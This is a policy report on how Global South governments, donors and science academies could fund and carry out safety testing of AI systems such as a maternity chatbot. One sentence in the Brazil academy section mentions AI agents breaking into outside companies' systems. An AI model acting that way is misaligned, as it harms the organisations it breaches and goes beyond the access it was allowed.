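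Suppose the health ministry will accept a maternity chatbot only if fewer than 5 per cent of its answers are harmful. The contract has to specify who runs the test, in which languages, what counts as harmful and how many harmful answers mean failure. That number is easy to get wrong. If the ministry asks 680 questions and allows up to 34 harmful answers (5 per cent), a chatbot with a true rate of 6 per cent will pass about 15 per cent of the time. If it allows only up to 24, a chatbot with a true rate of 5 per cent will pass less than one time in 20, and one with a true rate of 3 per cent will pass about four times in five.

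The ministry should keep the questions secret, because a supplier that had them could train the chatbot to answer those and little else. The questions should also include everyday speech. The UN scientific panel advises countries to test models in local languages and dialects before using them in public services, according to Boechat.

The contract also has to cover what happens after the launch. Thigo pointed out that a government can buy a laptop and use it for three years, but AI may change within two or three months. The contract should therefore require the supplier to announce each significant update and let the ministry repeat the test. If the chatbot fails, the ministry can suspend it. If the supplier doesn't fix it by an agreed date, the ministry can end the contract without a penalty and take its records to another supplier.

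This right to leave is of little use if the clinics can no longer work without the chatbot. Jonathan Shock, who directs the University of Cape Town's AI initiative, warned the roundtable that a government that has lost the skills to do a job itself will struggle to reverse a bad purchase. Mark Gaffley of the Global Center on AI Governance wanted governments to keep a non-digital alternative for people who cannot use the new system. For the maternity service, a telephone line staffed by midwives would preserve the skills and serve those people. Thigo added that governments should avoid depending on a single supplier.

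Enforcement is harder when the supplier is abroad. A local company has to obey domestic law, Thigo said, but a government may have to go to Silicon Valley to sue a foreign one. Few health ministries could afford that. A ministry would be safer paying every quarter, after the chatbot has passed its test, because in a dispute it would still have the money and the company would have to decide whether to sue.

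Good guidelines would start with whether the ministry needs AI at all. Okolo, who has worked with the World Bank on government purchasing, said that suppliers are bombarding African governments with products, many of which she considers unnecessary, and that many governments lack the staff to assess them. Thigo's team writes negotiation guides for officials in this position. The network could publish model clauses and test questions for many ministries to use.

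Procurement has no effect on products that the state doesn't buy. According to Thigo, Kenyans use ChatGPT for emotional advice more than for anything else, a use that no ministry has contracted for. A country still needs consumer protection or AI law for such products.

### Doubts at the launch

Natasha Crampton of Microsoft praised Samiksha but asked how anyone could extend such careful work to thousands of languages and "probably millions of different cultural settings". Her concern is justified. Samiksha has about 1,800 questions per language, so covering Africa's 2,000 or more languages at that rate would take at least 3.6 million questions. Chair said that the Masakhane African Language Hub was working on only 50 of those languages.

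Aneja replied that the network could help organisations agree on a shared vocabulary and methods. That would reduce the cost of designing each new test, but people would still have to write the questions and grade the answers. Crampton pointed to the $50 billion that Microsoft plans to invest in infrastructure across the Global South by 2030. More computing power would help testers run models, but they would still lack a second person qualified to grade answers in Yoruba.

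Karya may have a better answer, since it had signed up 134,565 workers by January 2026 and has built datasets in 70 languages. But most of these workers are not yet experienced graders. Karya had paid them $3.2 million, an average of about $24 each, which suggests that most had done little work.

Testers also don't need to cover every language at once. A ministry can start with the one product it intends to buy and the languages its patients speak. Quintin Chou-Lambert of the UN's digital technology office made a related point at the launch, saying that a single technical standard would not suit every context. A general chatbot is harder to test because anyone can use it in any language. Its developer may have to warn users about languages the developer has not tested.

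Amir Banifatemi, Cognizant's chief responsible AI officer, was more pessimistic about companies. "There is no penalty of not being safe", he told the session, adding that companies will not give safety enough attention until it appears in their financial planning. Nobody on the panel answered him directly. He offered the network open-source tools for reporting incidents, which would help governments learn what went wrong. But a company faces no penalty from a report unless someone acts on it. For products that governments buy, a contract can create that penalty by withholding the fee from a supplier that fails the quarterly test.

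Ravindran worried that too many networks were starting at once. He mentioned one in Africa, one in China that his colleagues had apparently never heard of, and the UN's network of capacity-building institutes, to which he also belongs. He asked how many of them a funder such as the Gates Foundation would want to support. He had originally imagined the new network as part of the international network of safety institutes, representing countries that have no seat there.

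Events in New Delhi supported him. The Global Network Initiative wrote in *From Delhi to Geneva* (2026) that it and the Centre for Communication Governance brought nearly 50 academics and civil society leaders to the city for two full-day events of their own. The African roundtable began at six o'clock, just as the launch was due to end. Thigo spoke at both and said he had been to about five such discussions that day. He advised African countries to "stop competing".

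Aneja agreed that the networks should coordinate, but did not say how. Ravindran suggested choosing problems that people can solve only by working across borders. For example, if a developer updates a model and its medical advice gets worse in Hausa, Telugu and Portuguese in the same week, testers in any one country might suspect a local fault. They would need to compare results with testers in other countries to see that the update was the cause.

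### Other networks and training programmes

Many related organisations do different work from the network, so they overlap with it less than their number suggests. The Global South Alliance is the closest in purpose. Aapti Institute in India, Data Privacy Brasil and Paradigm Initiative in Nigeria started it in 2022 to coordinate work on digital rights. It had 26 member organisations in July 2026, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026). The Global Digital Justice Forum, a similar coalition, has 45.

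These coalitions mostly produce joint statements. In its submission to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the Global South Alliance (2026) asked for funding for multilingual evaluations, independent audits and regional testing centres, so that countries could check systems before using them in welfare, health or policing. The Trustworthy AI network asked the same UN meeting for localised safety infrastructure and independent evaluation. Two such similar submissions probably achieve little more than one signed by both groups. The network's distinct contribution would be to carry out the tests both groups requested.

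Masakhane is narrower and more practical than the network. Its language hub builds datasets for African languages, which testers need before they can do anything else, and Chair promised the hub's 2026 benchmark work as its contribution to the network. The hub is a member of the network, so the two are more partners than rivals.

ILINA, a Kenyan programme, develops African researchers in AI governance and safety. Grace Chege, one of its junior research scholars, spoke on a panel recorded in Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025). ILINA organised the New Delhi roundtable with AI Safety South Africa, which trains people and researches evaluations. ILINA's size is unclear, but even a few researchers would matter in countries where, as Thigo told the roundtable, governments lack the talent to make AI policy and many officials think AI means ChatGPT.

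The Global Center on AI Governance reaches more people. It has a staff of 13, has trained more than 150 researchers, policymakers and others through its courses, and enrolled over 1,000 people in a free online course planned for 200. It also coordinates more than 150 researchers who collect data for an index of countries' responsible AI policies. The enrollment figure doesn't measure how many people finished the course, and the center's courses mainly teach law, ethics, policy and economics. They could help an official write a better contract for the maternity chatbot, but the ministry would still need people who can test the chatbot.

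### Working without legal powers

The network cannot force a company to hand over a model and has no right to see one before its release. Official institutes often have no such right either, and Orembo notes that their access depends on voluntary arrangements with developers. But a company has more reason to cooperate with the British or American government than with 15 research organisations.

Much testing needs no special access. Anyone can question a public chatbot, download an open model or interview the women who use a maternity service. This is enough to show whether the chatbot misses an emergency or recommends a dangerous dose. But outsiders lack the records of real conversations, which would show how often such mistakes happen. They also cannot check a new model for dangerous capabilities before its release.

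Thigo listed other obstacles at the launch, including too few people who know how to attack a model to find its weaknesses and too little computing power to run the tests. The University of Cape Town announced a partial remedy for the lack of computing power on the same day. Its African Compute Initiative will let researchers at other African universities use the university's computers and specialised chips, according to Shock.

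Publicity gives the network some influence. Samiksha has a public ranking of models, and a company that wants Indian customers will not want to be near the bottom. Thigo told the roundtable that large AI companies understand market pressure better than regulatory pressure. But a ranking can mislead if companies improve their scores on the published questions without improving anything else.

A government can give the network much of the access it lacks. A health ministry could require its supplier to let outside testers try the chatbot before launch and read anonymised conversations afterwards. The network's benchmarks would then influence whether clinics used the product. This makes the purchasing guidelines the most important of the five projects, but Aneja named no partner to lead them.

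## Foundations and donors

Foreign governments and foundations pay for much of the work on responsible AI in the Global South. British and Canadian aid, for example, funds three major projects at the Global Center on AI Governance: an African observatory, an international index and a safety hub in Cape Town. The center is one of the founders of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Most of the donors' money goes into building AI tools, training researchers and advising governments, and very little goes into testing whether the tools are safe.

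### Who pays for what

The programme with the most detailed public accounts is Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D). Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public body that funds research in poorer countries, launched it with Sweden's aid agency in 2020 on a budget of CAD20 million, according to IDRC's *Artificial Intelligence for Development*.

Britain became involved through the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, where Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced an £80 million partnership to reduce inequality and raise prosperity in Africa through AI (Mlanjira, *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development in world's poorest countries*). The partnership was mainly about using AI, although the summit was about the dangers of frontier models. Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, now provides £53 million of AI4D's £63.6 million for the five years to March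 2029. The programme's first annual review, FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025), lists 12 university laboratories in 11 African countries, three policy centres and several networks that pass on smaller grants.

Germany's development ministry funded FAIR Forward, which worked in seven countries from 2019 to 2026. Its results include 36 open language datasets and more than 50 AI models, according to *FAIR Forward Impact Report and Replication Kit* (Dubey, Salvi and colleagues, 2026).

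Private foundations also fund AI projects. Current AI, a non-profit launched at the Paris summit in 2025, aims to build a free public alternative to commercial AI. France gave it €100 million, and its other backers include the Ford and MacArthur foundations, DeepMind and Salesforce, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. The Volkswagen Foundation's *New 'Change!' Projects Use Research to Shape Change* describes a much smaller grant for a study of how African countries can gain more say in AI governance.

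| Funder | Sum | Period | Recipients | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCDO and IDRC (AI4D) | £63.6 million | 2024–2029 | University laboratories, policy centres and health projects, mostly in Africa | Research, adoption and governance |
| German development ministry (FAIR Forward) | Not known | 2019–2026 | Partners in Ghana, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa and Uganda | Adoption, training and governance |
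| Gates Foundation, jointly with AI4D | £8 million | Not known | A hub for African languages | Language data |
| Volkswagen Foundation | About €1.9 million | 2026–2030 | University of Bremen, with partners in Ghana, Nigeria and Spain | Governance research |
| Konrad Adenauer Stiftung | Not known | Not known | Centre for Communication Governance, Delhi | Research on safety institutes |
| Current AI | Over $400 million committed | Since 2025 | First grants to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon | Adoption, with some audit tools |

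Some of these sums are promises and others are grants, so they are not directly comparable. The MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI* announced an initial $400 million for Current AI and a target of $2.5 billion over five years. By July 2026 Current AI had awarded $3.2 million in first grants, or 0.8 per cent of the $400 million. Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, responded to doubts about the amount by saying that "scale is not always the measure". After the first of five years, the FCDO had paid out about 12 per cent of its share of AI4D, which is unremarkable for a programme still setting up laboratories.

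None of the six mainly funds safety testing, and none of the funders specialises in large-scale AI risk. The Cape Town hub is the closest to a safety programme. According to IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI*, it is the first laboratory in the AI4D network devoted to policy and governance. It works on technical reliability, protection against attackers and harms to women and girls. Its budget is not known.

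At about the same time, the UK government announced the AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact, a £2.75 million fund for research into which AI tools work and who benefits. This research could help a health ministry decide whether a maternity chatbot is worth buying, but researchers will find dangerous answers from the chatbot only if they look for them. Google's charitable arm is one of the four funders, so the alliance will need clear rules for studies of Google's products.

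### From a theme to a chatbot

Funders influence research mostly through the subjects of their calls. One AI4D call, as IDRC describes it, was for studies of how AI affects labour markets, productivity and inequality in Africa, with particular attention to marginalised people. A team that wanted to test whether hospital software gives dangerous advice would have had to seek funding elsewhere, however good its plan.

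The call's subject was a sensible choice. One AI4D project, which may have come out of this call, will track income and employment among informal workers in Ghana and Kenya over time, according to IDRC. AI4D's *Learning Agenda on the socio-economic and political impacts of AI in Africa* sets out the programme's wider priorities on the subject. AI4D wrote it with Genesis Analytics, a consultancy that IDRC had also hired to evaluate the programme's first phase.

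AI4D's work on reproductive and maternal health shows how a funder's theme can lead to a finished product. In its first phase, AI4D funded HASH, a network on the subject coordinated from Uganda. With HASH's support, the University of Embu in Kenya built BESHTE, a chatbot that encourages young people to get tested for HIV. It converses in English, Kiswahili and Sheng (a Kenyan urban slang), and about 500 young people have used it. According to the FCDO review, HASH's tools reached 1,100 people in the year to March 2025, which matched the target.

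AI4D now plans to build one assistant for sexual, reproductive and maternal health that its partners can introduce quickly in several countries. A ministry might want a very similar chatbot for its maternity clinics. The indicators in the FCDO's review count laboratories, datasets, publications, events, trained researchers, people reached and extra money raised, but none measures how often a chatbot gives a wrong or dangerous answer.

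A team whose funder counts users has more reason to find another 500 users than to pay two people to grade 680 answers in Sheng. BESHTE's answers may still be checked, because AI4D referred it to a mentoring scheme for responsible AI, where mentors can use an audit tool developed by the German programme.

### How funders measure success

The FCDO gave AI4D's first year an A+ in a review led by its own programme staff. The programme involved 66 policymakers in research and supported 27 events, against targets of 20 and 10. These figures show that AI4D was active and that officials were interested. The review recommends more realistic targets for research papers, after grantees produced 19 rather than the expected 10.

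AI4D's measure of its influence on policy is weaker. AI4D will count how many African and Asian countries improve their scores on the Global Index on Responsible AI, which the FCDO and IDRC also fund. In April 2025 the FCDO expected to report a positive result, but the Global Center on AI Governance only began collecting the data for the new scores in September.

The index's scores are not necessarily biased. The Global Center on AI Governance recruited its researchers through an open call that drew over 1,000 applicants, and it promised to release all the evidence so that others could check it. The first edition, in 2024, covered 138 countries, according to AI4D. But the index measures policies and institutions, so it cannot show whether AI has become safer. A country could rise in the index by adopting a good strategy without testing any chatbots.

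The German programme's figures have a similar problem. Dubey and colleagues report that over 165 million people benefit from improved governance frameworks, a number that makes sense only if it counts whole populations. It must include many people who have never used an AI system and some who have been treated unfairly by one.

Reporting also takes grantees' time. AI4D's staff visit projects, check budgets against IDRC's rules on daily rates and expenses, and collect data for every indicator. The funders have tried to make this easier. Grantees helped design the monitoring at a workshop in Dakar in 2024. In Asia, the FCDO and IDRC each pay for separate budget lines so that projects don't need financial approval from both.

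These demands favour organisations that already have accountants and experience with donors. The FCDO's review warns that a large inflow of money could overwhelm the small number of suitable African institutions. As one remedy, IDRC was considering channelling funds through larger intermediaries, which would help smaller groups with their finances but put another organisation between them and the funder.

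### Partners and end dates

Some grants put an institution in a rich country in charge. The Volkswagen Foundation's African project aims to counter "digital colonialism", according to ZeMKI's *Fostering Digital Pan-Africanism in AI Governance through Evidence and Action*, but a researcher at the University of Bremen leads it. The African partners are two media rights organisations, one in Accra and one in Lagos. Researchers at German universities lead all eight projects that the foundation chose in this round, so an African university probably could not have led this one.

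Other funders do not require a European or North American partner. A research call listed by ICTworks in 2026, for example, required at least three institutions from three different African countries and offered each between CA$50,000 and CA$300,000. This arrangement lets African researchers choose the method and keep the credit, although they still have to work within the funder's themes.

The African consortia can have up to three years of funding, the Bremen project has four, and the current phase of AI4D lasts five, so the common complaint about short grants does not fit these programmes particularly well. The difficulty for safety testing is that a clinic may use a chatbot for ten years, which is longer than even a five-year grant can cover.

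### Whose priorities

Critics of this system argue that donors set priorities for countries that did not choose them. AI4D's formal structure supports this criticism, because no government or researcher from Africa or Asia has a seat on its highest governing body. That body consists of one senior official from the FCDO and one from IDRC, who approve the plans, policies and budgets.

The donors' influence extends to national policy. AI4D's grantees contributed to the AI strategies of Senegal, Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda, South Africa and the African Union. FAIR Forward supported the strategies of Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda, so two foreign aid programmes had a part in Ghana's and Kenya's. But much of the drafting help came from local researchers, whose advice the governments had requested. It is therefore hard to tell whether the donors changed the content of the strategies or only paid for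 experts the governments would have wanted anyway.

Politics in the donor's country can also determine who gets money. Canada bars its public research funders from supporting researchers with links to organisations on a government list. IDRC was trying to find out how many researchers in Asia and the Pacific this rule would exclude. Under such a rule, a researcher in Vietnam could lose a grant because of a link that is acceptable in Vietnam.

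Corporate partners have a more direct interest in the results. The Global Center on AI Governance has worked with Google on training for African data protection authorities and on a white paper about cloud policy. Google sells cloud services and handles personal data that those authorities regulate. The training may well have been good, but an authority would be wise to get a second opinion on cloud contracts from someone with no commercial interest in them.

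Defenders of the donors reply that the work would not exist without them. The African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues examined all relied on temporary support. AI4D's laboratories find other money, but much of it is also foreign. The one at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana, for example, received €1.03 million from the French embassy. The defenders' claim is not true everywhere, since India pays for its 13 safety projects itself. Even where it is true, recipients could perhaps have more say over how they use the money.

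Recent cuts are evidence for both sides. The American aid agency USAID supported the launch of the index in 2024 and agreed to help pay for computing, before the US government restructured the agency. Bond's *New FCDO Annual Report lays bare devastating cuts to the poorest* (2026) reports that British aid will fall to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027/28. The FCDO's published plans contain only one line for digital work, £70 million over three years. *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?* (Vota, 2026) calculates that AI4D alone could take about half of it, though the FCDO has not confirmed that AI4D belongs under that line.

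Vota's main worry is that ministries in countries such as Kenya and Ghana will write digital plans that count on British support and discover that it is missing only when they try to carry them out. The work depends on donors, who can withdraw for reasons unrelated to its value. Donors who continue funding may also change what the money is for. FCDO's *Launching AI for development science breakthroughs* announces a newer programme that uses AI to speed up scientific discovery, which is worthwhile but will not provide ministries with people to test their chatbots.

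There is less evidence that donors' priorities are the wrong ones. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* repeats the complaint that global discussions of AI safety neglect present harms, such as targeted hate and damage to elections. That complaint hardly applies to AI4D or FAIR Forward, which emphasise inclusion, health, language and rights. If anything, these programmes neglect future risks. A researcher in Nairobi who shares Abungu and colleagues' worries about loss of control would find little funding to apply for under their published priorities.

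Grantees told the FCDO that the programme's overall direction had not changed much when Britain joined. This is weak evidence that they were satisfied, because the FCDO funds them. Feedback from one grantee did lead to changes in a mentoring scheme and in the design of scholarships, but not in the programme's subjects.

Funders could test the critics' charge by letting researchers choose their own subjects. Mozilla Foundation's *Research Grant* invited applicants in Southern and Eastern Africa to study how AI relates to human rights, disability, the environment or "another issue of your choosing". If AI4D set aside a tenth of its grants on similar terms and published a summary of every application, it could compare the applicants' subjects with its own. A large difference would support the charge, but the charge would be much weaker if most applicants still chose health, jobs and languages.

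### Pooled money from the South

Developing countries could finance the work together, alongside the global fund that the UN secretary-general has proposed. *South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that each government should begin by committing its own money, choosing its priorities and making one institution responsible. Outside donors should then "reinforce, not substitute for" these plans, because cooperation could otherwise deepen the dependence it was supposed to reduce.

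Governments that have made these commitments can share the cost of infrastructure, data and research, avoid duplicate spending, and negotiate jointly with technology companies and donors. Sharma and Munga see the emerging Africa AI Fund as one way to do this across the continent and want local companies to invest as well.

Sharma and Munga take India's scheme for AI chips as a model of how to spend public money. Private companies own and run the chips, while the government pays part of the users' costs and decides who gets access and at what price. Start-ups that benefit give the state a stake of about 2 to 4 per cent. Few countries have India's budget, technical talent or bargaining power, but Sharma and Munga think groups of countries could also let companies own the equipment while governments set the terms of its use. A fund for safety testing could work in a similar way, with universities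 paid to run the tests and member governments deciding which products to test.

Countries can pool data as well as money. More than 30 institutions in Latin America and the Caribbean have contributed data to LatAm-GPT, a regional language model coordinated from Chile. They generally keep ownership of the data and license it for specified uses, such as training and evaluating models. Health ministries could share test questions on these terms, under a licence that forbids showing the questions to suppliers.

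Lack of money is the most obvious obstacle to pooled financing. It is a serious one for large computing centres, but testing is much cheaper. If six East African countries set up an office of ten people to commission and repeat tests, at an assumed $50,000 a year per post including overheads, the office would cost $500,000 a year, or about $83,000 per country. That is roughly a twentieth of what AI4D spent in its first year. The tests themselves would cost extra, but a health ministry that can afford a national chatbot can probably afford its share.

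Organisation may be harder. Sharma and Munga point out that many necessary links between institutions do not exist yet, and that countries often cooperate through diplomatic forums badly suited to technical work. India's earlier project to connect African hospitals and universities with Indian ones had some success but suffered from delays, bureaucracy and confusion about who was responsible for what. Sharma and Munga recommend small working groups of people who already run such systems, with a deadline and a practical product to deliver.

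Southern funders can also bring the wrong priorities. From the 1970s, Brazil shared farming techniques from its Cerrado savannah with countries including Mozambique, Ghana and Senegal. The techniques raised yields in some regions but sometimes contributed to soil degradation and water shortages. Farmers and researchers in Mozambique and Zambia had to develop versions that used less water. An AI testing method designed in Delhi might need as much adaptation in Maputo.

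A pooled fund would therefore need rules to stop its largest contributor from becoming another donor with its own agenda. The simplest rules would give each member one vote, whatever it pays, and let it choose at least one product a year to test. The FCDO or the Gates Foundation could match the members' payments without getting a vote. The members would still have to agree to keep paying if the donors left.

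## What science academies do about AI at home

Most countries already have a science academy, a national body of respected scientists meant to advise government and speak for science. It can set its own agenda without a foreign donor. Some academies also run research institutes or distribute public research money. Academies in several countries of the Global South have worked on AI since 2019. They have said a lot about training, funding and research, but very little about how to check whether an AI system is safe.

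### Two kinds of academy

In India, Brazil, South Africa and Nigeria, the academy is mainly a society of scientists who elect one another. The South African academy (ASSAf) is the best documented, thanks to an independent review, *Academy of Science of South Africa Institutional Review Report* (Chithambo, Cuff and colleagues, 2022). Four members must nominate a candidate, and at least two of them must know the candidate. The whole membership then votes in a secret ballot. At the end of 2020, ASSAf had 541 members, who work for it without pay, and 39 full-time staff.

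The academies of China, Egypt and Vietnam are state bodies. The Chinese Academy of Sciences elects distinguished scientists and runs more than 100 research institutes, some of which develop AI. The Vietnam Academy of Science and Technology is a government agency with its own institutes. Egypt's Academy of Scientific Research and Technology mainly funds and coordinates research done elsewhere.

An academy's ability to test AI depends heavily on whether it has research staff or can fund them. Suppose a health ministry asks its academy whether a maternity chatbot is safe. The Chinese or Vietnamese academy could assign the testing to an institute with salaried engineers and computers, and the Egyptian one could pay a university to do it. An academy of elected fellows could assemble an excellent committee, with an obstetrician, a linguist and a statistician, but it would have nobody to put 680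 questions to the chatbot and grade the answers.

ASSAf lists AI tools for academic publishing on its web page *Artificial Intelligence*, but states that it has not tested them and advises users to evaluate the tools themselves. That advice is reasonable for a journal editor choosing a grammar checker, but a clinic choosing an AI tool would need more help.

### How an academy gives advice

An academy may advise on request or choose to study a subject itself. South African law allows the Academy of Science of South Africa (ASSAf) to do either. In India, a survey on how easy it is to do research grew out of an initiative of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. The Indian National Science Academy began work in July 2025, drafted a questionnaire with outside experts, tested it, and collected about 870 responses. The science minister launched the report in April 2026, according to the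 academy's *CSTIP events*.

Academies also answer public consultations, which is faster because the government has already written the text. In December 2025, Academia Brasileira de Ciências and SBPC (2025), Brazil's academy and its main scientific association, responded to the consultation on the government's ten-year science strategy. They wanted the strategy to guide decisions and budgets across all ministries, not only the science ministry.

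Academies appoint working groups for larger studies. Brazil's academy gave its AI report to 16 researchers led by Virgílio Almeida, a computer scientist and one of its vice-presidents, according to UFRJ's *Brazilian Academy of Science Releases Document on AI*. Each group gathers evidence and debates until its members agree on a text. At ASSAf, other experts then review the draft, and the academy's council considers it before publication. A full study can take several years, whereas a short statement can appear within days.

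The government decides what to do with a study after it is published. ASSAf admits that governments have not consistently turned its studies into policy, and Chithambo and colleagues recommend a five-page summary of each one for busy officials. Shorter reports would help, but officials also have quicker ways to get advice. One person told the reviewers that it was easier to call a meeting with the scientists than to approach them through the academy. India's government has its own principal scientific adviser, whose office counts the national AI programme among the initiatives it developed.

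### What the academies have published on AI

The five academies in the table have little record of work on AI safety. None is known to have tested an AI system for public use or proposed a body to do so.

| Academy | Main work on AI | On safety or testing | Government response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Report, November 2023 | Describes risks, proposes no testing body | National AI plan has similar themes |
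| South Africa | Publishing guidelines, a forum, a statement in June 2026 | Checks on the use of AI in policymaking | Minister has a separate expert panel |
| India | No AI report from its policy centre, December 2025 to July 2026 | None known | None known |
| Malaysia | A study of the country's long-term future | None known | National AI roadmap took it into account |
| Nigeria | Workshop on AI and work, November 2019 | None known | None known |

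The fullest of these documents is *Recomendações para o avanço da inteligência artificial no Brasil* (2023), from the Academia Brasileira de Ciências. It appeared a week after the Bletchley Park summit but has a very different emphasis. The academy mainly feared that Brazil would become a mere user of AI designed abroad, which would harm its security, sovereignty and industry. It recommended spending about 1 billion reais a year for five years, possibly through a new agency. It also recommended multidisciplinary research centres, scholarships that can compete with company salaries, and a national policy on who may use Brazilian data.

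The academy recognised part of the testing problem, writing that Brazil lacked the broad command of large language models needed to analyse their results and criticise the products built on them. In 2016 the country produced fewer than 400 doctorates in computing, and many graduates were leaving for better pay abroad. The academy proposed training more researchers and expected that some of them would examine companies' products critically, but it did not suggest making this anyone's job.

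One of the academy's own examples shows why that matters. Researchers have built a neural network that uses recordings of the heart's electrical activity to recognise Chagas disease, a parasitic infection common among poor people in rural Latin America. The academy presents this as a way to treat patients earlier. Before a rural clinic relied on it, someone would have to find out how many infected patients it misses, including when the recordings come from the clinic's own equipment, which may be old. A ten-person testing office costing about $500,000 a year would have added only 0.25 per cent to the sum the academy requested.

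The academy worried mostly about too much regulation. It wanted lawmakers to justify each restriction and explain why existing laws were not enough, and it wanted companies and researchers to have controlled settings for testing new products. It listed serious harms, including discrimination, manipulation, loss of privacy and unexpected failures in the energy system, but also warned that some people might fixate on dangers closer to science fiction than to reality. That warning looks misguided three years later, now that AI agents have broken into outside companies' systems.

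The Brazilian government adopted much of the same agenda. Its national AI plan has five parts: infrastructure and development, training, public services, business innovation, and regulation, according to MCTI's *Ata de Reunião* (2025), the minutes of a science ministry council meeting in July 2024. The Brazilian government's *AI for the Good of All* (2025) lists the academy's president, Helena Nader, among the representatives of science. This gave the academy a chance to be heard, but the overlap doesn't prove that it influenced the plan, because almost any group of Brazilian researchers would have asked for money, computers and training. Legislators have gone further than the academy on safety, as the Senate's AI bill includes impact assessments that the academy's report did not propose.

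The Academy of Science of South Africa (ASSAf) began its work on AI with publishing, one of its main activities. After a series of webinars in 2024 and 2025, ASSAf says it produced guidelines on using AI tools in research papers, then set up a forum to bring together universities, government, companies and civil society. A steering committee was still organising the wider forum in May 2026.

South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the country's draft national AI policy after the news site News24 reported that several academic journals cited in the draft were fictitious, according to Wits University's *Professor Benjamin Rosman leads South Africa’s AI policy panel*. In its response, the Academy of Science of South Africa (ASSAf, 2026) called for officials to disclose when they use AI to write policy, check its output, record their sources and submit the result to independent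 experts. It also asked for support for African languages and local datasets, which testers need.

These are good rules for writing a policy, but a ministry could not use them to determine whether its chatbot was safe. In both cases, someone independent has to check what the AI produces before the public depends on it. The academy asks for "reliable and fit-for-purpose" models in policymaking, but it could also have said who should establish that a model is reliable, and how.

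The episode is also a little embarrassing for the academy. Its steering committee had studied the draft and found that it needed clearer concepts and more coherent analysis. But it was journalists who exposed the false references, even though ASSAf reviews academic journals and few organisations in South Africa know more about them. Academies exist to make sure that policy rests on sound evidence, but for the new policy this is the first task of the minister's expert panel, which is led by Benjamin Rosman of Wits University and is separate from the academy.

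India's academy is active on policy but has paid less attention to AI. Indian National Science Academy's *INSA Centre for Science, Technology & Innovation Policy* says the academy's policy centre is meant to be a national platform for independent research. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the centre worked on the research survey, energy policy, and the path from basic science to advanced technology. None of the reports it lists is about AI. BioSpectrum India's *10 countries come together to draw up roadmap for Global South* (2026) describes how, in the same period, the academy convened its counterparts from other countries to draft a joint BRICS statement on responsible AI. The academy therefore led this discussion without a national study of its own to draw on. Most Indian expertise on AI safety is in the institutes of technology that run the government's safety projects.

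Malaysia provides the clearest case of a government using an academy's work, though not on safety. According to the Asia Society, Malaysia's AI roadmap for 2021 to 2025 took account of seven other documents relevant to AI. Only one was from the Academy of Sciences Malaysia, a long-range study of the country's future, so the academy's influence was modest. The proposal for a Malaysian AI safety institute came from ISIS Malaysia, a foreign policy think tank, in its *AI Governance* (2024).

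The Nigerian Academy of Science took up AI early. In November 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT, it held a two-day workshop in Lagos on how big data and AI would change work and what Nigerians should learn as a result. The communiqué is the academy's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (AI) Stakeholders’ Workshop* (2019). It's hard to find any effect on policy. In its draft *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), the Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy thanks a business school, a data science organisation and several public bodies by name. The academy may be among the unnamed "other stakeholders", but it evidently wasn't central to the strategy.

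### How ready research systems are

The broadest study of the resources available to scientists in these countries is *Preparing National Research Ecosystems for AI* (2026), by the International Science Council, a worldwide association of academies, research councils and scientific unions. It covers 26 countries, mostly with small or medium-sized research systems. Most are in the Global South, including Benin, Cambodia and Uruguay, but the study also covers countries such as Australia, Hungary and Romania.

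It relies mainly on country chapters, usually written by people who work in the country. The editors also held workshops in Kuala Lumpur, Santiago, Muscat and Nairobi, and analysed 317 publications from 2018 to 2023 to identify 45 issues that matter when scientists start to use AI. They then rated each country as mature, partial or lacking in four areas: AI strategy, computing, workforce planning and funding.

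Insiders notice things a visiting consultant would miss, but they may be lenient towards their own institutions. Benin's chapter comes from its digital ministry, which is in effect assessing itself. Insiders did not write every chapter, since the same three people wrote those on Fiji and Singapore. The 45 issues also rely heavily on research from rich countries. Britain and the United States account for 22 per cent of the publications, while India, the only large developing country besides China among the ten leading contributors, accounts for 3 per cent.

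Every country reported too few people who know both AI and a particular scientific field, and too little capacity to retrain its existing scientists. A maternity chatbot, for example, needs testers with both kinds of knowledge, because a programmer may not recognise the signs of pre-eclampsia and a midwife may not know how to design a fair test. Low pay and poor equipment also drive trained people abroad, a problem reported in Fiji.

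The countries differ most in their access to computing. Singapore has committed more than 500 million Singapore dollars to expanding high-performance computing. Kenya and Rwanda depend on commercial cloud services and lack reliable internet connections. A university whose connection keeps failing would struggle even to query an online chatbot. The International Science Council recommends that small countries pool computers and data storage by region.

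Nearly all the countries have trouble with data. Institutions record it differently, its quality is uneven, and the rules on sharing it across borders are unclear. Namibia has no comprehensive data protection law, so a clinic there that wanted to give university testers its patients' real questions would have little guidance on whether it could, and a careful manager might well refuse. Clear rules for sharing anonymised messages could help testing there more than a new computer would.

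The study has grown from 12 countries in its first edition, published in March 2024, to 26 in its third. The second edition, the International Science Council's *Preparing National Research Ecosystems for AI* (2025), added six countries and updated four earlier chapters. The third added eight more countries: Egypt, Fiji, Hungary, Kenya, Namibia, Romania, Rwanda and Singapore. It also has a much longer comparison of the countries and recommends actions. However, the analysis of publications still dates from September 2023, and 12 of the 26 chapters date from 2024. The ratings therefore compare Kenya in 2026 with Brazil in 2024, and two years is a long gap in this field.

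According to the study, countries still have no clear roadmap for adopting AI in science, and the questions its editors posed in 2024, such as those on funding, careers and data standards, remain largely open. National AI strategies still rarely set rules for research, such as how scientists should disclose and verify work done with AI.

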